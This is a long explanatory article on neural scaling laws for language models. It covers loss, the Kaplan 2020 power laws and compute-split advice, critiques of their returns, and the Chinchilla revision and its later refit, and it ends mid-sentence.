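# Neural scaling laws: how well compute predicts AI capability, and why gains speed up and level off

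## What is a neural scaling law?

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. For language models, the error is how far off the model is when it predicts the next piece of text. The curve is usually a power law, in which every tenfold increase in a resource cuts the error by the same fraction. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the curve to their errors, and use it to predict the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. In *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe credits these forecasts with giving developers the confidence to keep investing in larger training runs.

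"Law" is a generous term for a scaling law, which is an empirical pattern. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes scaling laws as a remarkably consistent empirical finding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a scaling law may summarize what happens without fully explaining what causes it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Studies also differ in their choice of equation, training setup and fitting method, and each choice can change the curve.

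### Loss

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct next tokens.

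*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an illustration. If each word counts as one token, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.50 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The loss, which scores these guesses, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, measured in nats per token. Here the logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91 after the sign change, so the loss is 2.30. If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 2.07.

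Loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the next token of text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. Papers also call it cross-entropy, or log-perplexity, since raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. In the example the perplexity is 10, so on average the model does as well as someone guessing at random among ten equally likely tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each one equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

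Loss also measures compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. A loss of 2.30 nats per token equals 3.32 bits, which is exactly the average number of bits per token that an ideal compression scheme built on the model would need to store the text being measured.

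A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on. Computer code may be easier or harder to predict than prose, and a vocabulary that splits words into smaller tokens changes the loss per token. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their fitted constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses measured on text from the company's own codebase. Another developer's losses on a different text would not be comparable, even though both are in nats per token.

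### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters, written N, are the adjustable weights of the network. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, a simple approximation links the three:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, which adds another four. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about a day and a half if it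 never idled.

In this formula, D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. The standard run in the 2020 study had 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to 131 billion tokens from a collection of about 23 billion, so the model processed each passage nearly six times. The formula also assumes a dense network, which uses all its weights on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and for those N has to count only the weights used per token.

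The same C is enough to train a large model briefly or a small model for longer, and the two will not reach the same loss. Drawing a curve of loss against compute means assuming a good split between model size and training length.

### Power laws and exponents

In its simplest form the law is L = A·C^(−a), where L is the loss and A and a are constants that researchers fit to data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

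log L = log A − a·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. That is why papers on scaling draw their graphs with both axes logarithmic: a power law shows up as a straight line, and a departure from it as a bend.

The slope a is the exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−a). With an exponent of 0.05, about what Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, that multiplies the loss by 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by 21 percent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute.

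A pure power law heads toward zero, and the loss on real text cannot. Nobody can know for certain which word a stranger will write next, and no amount of training changes that. The more general form therefore has a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove. The term A·C^(−a) is the reducible loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds E. A scales the reducible loss, and a sets how fast it shrinks as compute, C, grows. An invented example with E = 1.5, a = 0.15 and a reducible loss that starts at 1 illustrates this.

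| Compute (relative) | Reducible part | Loss | Fall from the row above | Fall per unit of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | | |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.21 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 0.00016 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 0.000012 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. The reduction per unit of compute shrinks about fourteenfold from one row to the next.

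The floor is easy to miss. A straight line through the first two rows on logarithmic axes would give a loss of 1.52 for the last row instead of 1.75, and further out it would drop below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without an E. They saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but noted that the trend had to flatten eventually before the loss reached zero.

### The learning curve of 2017

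The standard picture of the whole curve predates the 2020 laws. It comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. They used about 50 years of processor time on machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained on increasingly large subsets of each training set, starting in some cases below a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. The horizontal axis of their curve is therefore the amount of training data, not compute.

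The loss followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were very different. For word-level language models the exponent was about 0.066, so ten times the text cut the loss by 14 percent. For image classification it was 0.35, so ten times the images cut the loss by 55 percent. Existing theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs lowered the loss by changing A in the formula above, but they left the exponent a alone. For example, two quite different designs for word prediction had almost exactly the same exponent.

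Hestness and colleagues summarized their results in a sketch of a curve with three regions. On the left, with very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers, which had to choose among 1,000 categories, stayed at the loss of a random guess, about 6.9, until they had roughly 25 images per category. The middle is the power-law region, where the curve is straight. On the right, the curve flattens toward an error that more data can't remove, partly because the task is inherently uncertain and partly because of flaws such as mislabeled examples.

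The evidence for the right-hand end was thin, because the team reached it only in toy problems. In real applications, the curves that flattened did so for other reasons. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, because they had run out of capacity. Larger models continued down the line. The language models began to drift off the line once they trained on a few percent of the available text. The researchers took this as a sign of bad settings, and adjusting the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. A flat loss curve may therefore mean that the model has hit the floor, but a model that is too small or badly tuned produces much the same curve.

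### Three different curves

When people argue about whether "scaling" still works, they may have any of three graphs in mind.

One is the graph described so far, which plots loss against compute. Of the three, its points lie closest to their trend line, because one team can train all the models the same way and test them on the same text.

Another kind of scaling curve shows how a model's score on a task changes with compute. The score might be the percentage of exam questions the model answers correctly or of programming problems it solves. Loss, by contrast, is an average over every token of the test text, most of which has nothing to do with the task. Discussing OpenAI's figures, Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at solving tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

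The last one plots the best available capability over time. One measure of this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains and which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, scores about 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores about 161. A scaling law alone can't account for that rise, because over those months developers could not only use more compute but also find better algorithms, collect better data, or do more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for solving tasks.

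Reinforcement learning is the main reason loss and capability diverge. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on it at all. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. For models whose weights anyone can download, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) that ECI scores at a fixed loss still rise about half as fast as the best open models' scores do, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

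The chart that Pachocki published in November 2026 is a hybrid of these graphs, showing loss against date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If compute grew tenfold at regular intervals and nothing else changed, each row of the table above would correspond to a date, and loss would fall by less each year. The faster fall therefore means that something else changed, not that a scaling law has started to bend downward. Compute may have grown more quickly, for example, or the training method or the data may have improved. The chart doesn't include compute, so we can't tell from it which of these happened. Raschka says he would still love to see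 the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Under a power law, loss has no phase of accelerating returns to compute. It falls at a rate of aA·C^(−a−1), which shrinks as C grows for any positive exponent a. Returns can accelerate only at the far left of the 2017 sketch, where a model first does better than guessing and begins to follow the power law, and large language models passed that point long ago. Any super-linear phase would therefore have to be in task scores. A score can stay near zero over a long range of compute, climb from 2 percent to 40 percent with the next tenfold increase, which is more than proportional, and then flatten as it nears 100 percent.

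## What did Kaplan and colleagues find in 2020?

The 2017 Baidu study had mostly plotted loss against the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues, a team based mainly at OpenAI, fitted power laws relating loss to parameters, tokens and compute. They then wrote formulas for how these resources interact, and used them to work out how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and a longer training run.

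### The experiments

The models were transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion, and the team held back another 660 million tokens to measure the loss. The team also varied the shape of the networks, the context length (how much text a model can process at once, 1,024 tokens in most runs) and the batch size (the number of tokens a model processes for each update to its weights).

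Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. In a small model, this table holds most of the parameters. A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 6.4 million embedding parameters and 0.4 million others. In a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table makes up about 5 percent of the total. Networks of different depths fell on different curves when the team counted every parameter, but nearly all of them fell on one line when the team left out the embeddings.

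For a given parameter count, a transformer's shape made little difference to its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 percent of a 48-layer network of about the same size. By the team's law for model size, though, closing a 3 percent gap would take nearly 50 percent more parameters. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older kind of network, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use.

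The team also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text that the models had not trained on. As the loss on WebText2 fell, the loss on these texts fell too, staying higher by a roughly constant amount, so the improvement extended beyond WebText2.

### Three power laws

Each of the three laws applies when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

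L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16 percent | about 9,000 times |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 20 percent | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11 percent | about 1 million times (2²⁰) |

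Compute has the smallest exponent because it must cover increases in both parameters and tokens. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the compute.

The evidence for the three laws is uneven. For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on all of WebText2 until further training barely lowered the loss. For the compute law, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached for each amount of compute. The parameter law holds over six orders of magnitude and the compute law over eight. The data law covers little more than two, and it comes from a single network design, with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters, which the team trained on subsets of WebText2 until the test loss stopped falling.

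### Model size and data together

If a model is large and its training set small, it starts to overfit, which means that it learns quirks of the training text that don't carry over to other text. The team described this with one formula for both quantities:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The formula reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, because the D term vanishes, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited, because the N term vanishes. The constants differ a little from those above because the team fitted them again. They chose this form partly to get those two limits right and partly because they argued that overfitting should shrink in proportion to 1/D. They said they would not have had much confidence in that argument without data to support it.

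For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss about 2 percent higher on 22 billion tokens than on unlimited data. That is about the smallest difference the team could detect, because two runs that differed only in their random starting point could end 0.02 nats apart. With a tenth as much text, the loss would be 13 percent higher than with unlimited data. The increase depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data to keep it the same. The formula fitted well except on the smallest training set, where the model had gone through all the text after only 40 updates.

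This is a rule for avoiding overfitting. It doesn't tell a developer how to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

### Splitting a compute budget

For that, the team needed to know the loss of a model partway through training, when data is not the constraint. They fitted this formula:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, or weight updates, with a very large batch. The size term, which contains N, is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever. The training term, which contains S, is the extra loss from stopping early.

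If a model with 1 billion parameters trains for 10,000 steps, the size term is 2.35 and the training term is 0.31, which gives a loss of about 2.65. With ten times as much compute, the developer could train the same model for ten times as many steps, which lowers the loss to 2.40, or train a model ten times larger for the same number of steps, which lowers it to 2.27. The larger model has the lower loss because the training term was already small, and even removing that term altogether would only lower the loss to 2.35.

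Batch size is the other thing that compute can buy. At each step, training averages the weight changes that would reduce the error on each token in the batch. A small batch makes this average noisy. Beyond a certain size, though, extra tokens barely improve the average, and processing them wastes compute. The critical batch size lies between these extremes. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. The team found that it depends on the loss the model has reached and not on the model's size:

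B = 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens

That is about 260,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and about 1 million at a loss of 3. Most of the team's runs used a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, which was too large early in training and too small later. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, which waste the least compute. This correction changed the compute exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. They recommended using the corrected law for predictions, which the table above shows.

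The best split follows from these two formulas. Total compute is C = 6NBS, so we can replace S in the learning-curve formula with C/(6NB). For a fixed C, the loss is lowest at the N where the training term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10 percent, of the size term. A developer should therefore stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level that model would eventually reach.

As the budget grows, the two terms have to shrink together to keep that ratio. For the loss to fall to L:

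- parameters must grow as L^(−1/0.077), or L^−13.0
- steps must grow as L^(−1/0.76), or L^−1.3
- the batch must grow as L^−4.8

Multiplying these shows that compute grows as L^−19.1, so loss falls as C^−0.052, close to the C^−0.050 that the team measured directly. Parameters account for 13.0 of the 19.1, so they should grow as about C^0.68. The paper's calculation gives an exponent of 0.71. In the best runs, parameters grew as C^0.73, batch size as C^0.24 and steps as C^0.03.

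Most of the compute goes to parameters because loss responds to them so weakly. A modest number of extra steps shrinks the training term a lot, while it takes an enormous increase in parameters to shrink the size term as much.

The number of tokens is the batch size times the number of steps, so it grows as about C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be 5.4 times as large but train on only 1.9 times as much text. For a billionfold increase in compute, the model grows nearly 4 million times larger, the text grows 270 times, and the number of steps less than doubles.

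*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the rule for model size in FLOP:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

A budget of 10²¹ FLOP would then train a model with 7.7 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens, or roughly three tokens per parameter. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens, or about one token for every eight parameters.

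This went against the normal practice of training a model until it had almost stopped improving. By the team's formulas, training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping at 10 percent above its fully trained loss, instead of 2 percent, reaches the same loss with 65 percent less compute. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 percent more compute. The team concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data."

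The team acknowledged a weakness in their advice to use short training runs. They had tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, for runs that continued until convergence, and had not tried higher rates for short runs. In 2022 the Chinchilla study at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference between the two findings largely to the 2020 study's omission of embeddings and the small size of its models.

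### Is the return on compute poor?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people have taken these results for good news when they show very poor returns. The line on the 2020 graph of loss against compute falls steadily, but the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only about half of one. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ PF-days.

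Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. By that measure, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. In Ord's view, better algorithms don't solve this, because they cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year but don't change the exponent.

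The arithmetic is right, but how bad the result looks depends on measuring accuracy as 1/L, and there is no special reason to do that. Measured by perplexity, the same fall from 6 to 3 nats takes a model from guessing among about 400 equally likely tokens to guessing among 20. Part of the loss is also irreducible, so halving it may be impossible with any amount of compute. If the floor were 1.7 nats, an improvement from 2.0 to 1.9 would cut the total loss by only 5 percent but the reducible part by a third. Kaplan and colleagues make a similar point by imagining that someone adds random tokens to every passage, which would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove. The distance from that noise floor would then be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and even a small decrease in that distance might bring a large gain in quality.

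The abilities a model gains as its loss falls matter more than the loss itself. The 2020 paper compares loss to total economic growth, which is smooth but doesn't show which inventions produced it. Smooth improvement in loss might likewise hide changes in ability that seem qualitative. This was a conjecture, and the paper left later work to test whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks.

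Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict small images pixel by pixel and then retrained them to recognize what the images showed. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, models with more than about 10 million parameters already seemed close to the irreducible loss. Yet their classification error kept falling along a smooth power law as they grew. The researchers concluded that much of the meaning in an image lies in the "last few bits" near the irreducible loss. The result covers only one task and one kind of data, but it is a clear case of ability improving while loss barely changed.

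By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2. With an exponent of 0.05, that should lower the loss by only 19 percent, but Ord agrees that there was "a very perceptible leap" between the two models. Gwern (2020), in *Scaling Hypothesis*, urged people to read samples of GPT-3's writing because benchmark graphs gave a poor sense of the variety of things it could do.

Ord accepts much of this. The essay concludes that quality scales badly with resources but that real-world effects may scale much better. If an AI system could do a large share of human work, it might repay a thousandfold increase in cost. Whether the return is poor then depends on how much a nat is worth, which a scaling law doesn't measure.

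### Where two of the laws collide

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. The compute law applies when developers follow the recommended split, in which the amount of text grows slowly as compute (C) increases. The data law sets a minimum loss for a given amount of text, however large the model. When text grows at the recommended rate, that minimum falls only as C^−0.03. The loss in the compute law falls as C^−0.05, so it must eventually drop below the minimum.

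The paper's published constants show this happening:

| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens under the recommended split | Loss from the compute law | Lowest possible loss from the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

The last row is impossible because a model would have to learn more from 1.5 trillion tokens than the data law allows.

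Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, but caution that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the rounded constants behind the table moves the crossing closer to 10⁵ PF-days and 1.5 nats, which shows how sensitive the estimate is to rounding. The estimate was also a long extrapolation. A standard run of the team's largest model would take about 14 PF-days, and the crossing is at about 700 times that much compute.

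The team cautiously concluded that at least one of the laws must fail at or before this point. More boldly, they conjectured that the crossing might mark where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss (the entropy of language), and the curve would level off there or earlier. A token in WebText2 averages 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character.

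The conjecture looks weaker after the work on images. Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing there after subtracting the irreducible loss from both curves, so the crossing can't be the irreducible loss. They point out that two straight lines with different slopes have to meet somewhere.

They suggested a different explanation, based on how much a model learns from reading a passage once. A small model learns only part of what the passage could teach it. Larger models learn more, which is one reason the compute law is so steep. Once a single reading captures nearly all there is to learn, the compute curve should bend and follow the shallower data law. Loss would keep falling past the point where the two laws cross, but more slowly, and the way to lower it would be to add more text. The learning curves for both images and language did move closer to the data law as models grew.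 The researchers still presented this as a hypothesis, and they expected that the best split between model size and data might have to change.

The crossing, at 10⁴ PF-days, equals 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released within months of the 2020 paper, used about a third of that compute, though the paper describes the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times the crossing level. In December 2026 Our World in Data, using estimates from Epoch AI, listed GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest known training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly 1,100 times the crossing level. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, this total includes fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so pretraining alone used less.

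These runs don't directly test the predicted breakdown, because that prediction assumes training text grows only as C^0.27. Wolfe notes that developers usually train smaller models on more data than the 2020 split recommends, since smaller models are cheaper to run. More text lowers the limit set by the data law and moves the crossing to higher compute.

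## Why was the 2020 advice on model size revised?

In the two years after the 2020 paper, developers put most of their extra compute into bigger models, relying on a rule that came from models at least a hundred times smaller than their own. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the largest had about half a token per parameter.

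In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) re-examined the 2020 advice on model size using models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that the large models of the time were far too big for the amount of text used to train them.

### Three ways to find the best split

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

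One method was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time and record which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

Another method was to fix the compute budget. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes until each had used the full budget. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text. This best size grew in proportion to C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The same procedure gave exponents of 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

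Finally, they fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs and calculated the best split from it. That gave 0.46.

Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. With an exponent near 0.5, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate, so the ratio stays at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

For a small budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the 2020 and 2022 laws both give a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on about 20 billion tokens. (The 2020 formula takes the minimum compute as its input, which is half of what a run at the critical batch size uses. Entering the full budget instead gives 1.7 billion parameters.) If compute grows a thousandfold, the 2020 law multiplies parameters by 155 (1,000^0.73) and tokens by 6.5 (1,000^0.27), while the 2022 law multiplies both by about 32.

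| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| 1,000 times the compute, 2020 law | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 |
| 1,000 times the compute, 2022 law | 32 billion | 630 billion | 20 |

The starting point lies inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. The other two rows are at about a hundred times the scale of their largest standard run, where the model sizes given by the laws differ by a factor of five.

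### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first ran a small test using 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. By their reading, the 2020 law gave an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters for that much compute, while their own law gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

The researchers estimated that Gopher's compute budget suited a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, they used that budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 percent,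 compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent. Its loss was also lower on every part of the Pile, a large and varied body of text.

This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and kept a more precise copy of those weights. In a trial with 680 million parameters, those two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which may have included more of the test material, so the team gave less weight to the loss comparisons. The team had only two comparable runs at that scale, Chinchilla and Gopher.

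### A formula for the split

The formula the team fitted has one term for each thing that keeps the loss up:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the cost of having a model of limited size, and the third is the cost of stopping after a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues reported

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

To find the best split for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. This gives

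αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1 percent more tokens. Both cost the same, so there is nothing to gain from moving compute between them. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). How fast the best model grows therefore depends only on α and β. If they are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute. In the 2020 formula, a tenfold gap between the two exponents had sent most of the compute to parameters.

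However, the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published don't match Chinchilla, the model they trained. The constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. The gap is wider for larger models. A model with 1 trillion parameters would need 94 trillion tokens according to the formula, but 21 trillion according to the estimate from the training curves.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. The four researchers, at Epoch AI, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They then refitted the constants without five runs that had very little text per parameter, which no version of the formula fitted well.

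| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Growth of best N with compute | C^0.46 | C^0.51 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | |

With the new constants, the formula matches the other two methods and Chinchilla. For Gopher's budget, it gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

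The precision of the original result had revealed the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for parameters between 0.454 and 0.455, while the refit gives a range about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a range as narrow as the original would have taken about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team had between 400 and 500.

The error arose because the DeepMind team's fitting program stopped too soon. The program adjusts the constants step by step until the mismatch with the data stops improving. The team had averaged the mismatch over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped early. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on random samples of the runs, but those fits also stopped close to where they had started, so they gave similar results. One of the paper's lead authors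 confirmed this account. Rounding added further error, because the fitted value of β was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw in the 2022 paper. Its parameter counts differ by as much as 15.2 percent from those a standard formula gives for the same networks. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was still about 20 whichever count they used.

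The refitted formula also shows what was wrong with the big models of 2020 to 2022. The losses below are its predictions for DeepMind's training text, not measurements.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.99 |
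| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Most of the loss that the first three models could still remove was in the data term, which a bigger model does not reduce. Megatron-Turing NLG used 70 percent more compute than Gopher for an improvement of about 0.005 nats. In the thousandfold example, the formula gives a loss of 2.06 for the 2020 split and 2.03 for the 2022 split. Although this difference is small, an even split could reach 2.06 with less than half the compute.

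The refit leaves both the best model size and the loss floor uncertain. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data. The refit also raised the estimated floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82. That change of 0.12 nats is nearly as large as Chinchilla's estimated distance from the new floor, 0.16 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that their line for the best model size bent slightly downward at high compute, so even an exponent of 0.5 might be too high for very large budgets.

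### What went wrong in 2020

Both teams trained transformers on web text and found power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed because of the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every run. When they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. That made training on less text look worse than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that the 2020 team extrapolated from the early part of training.

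Two studies from June 2024 tested the idea, and neither supports it.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, puts most of the blame on how the 2020 team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table, which grows in proportion to the network's width. If a network gets deeper as it gets wider, its other parameters grow as the cube of the width. So the table grows only as the cube root of the rest:

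total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

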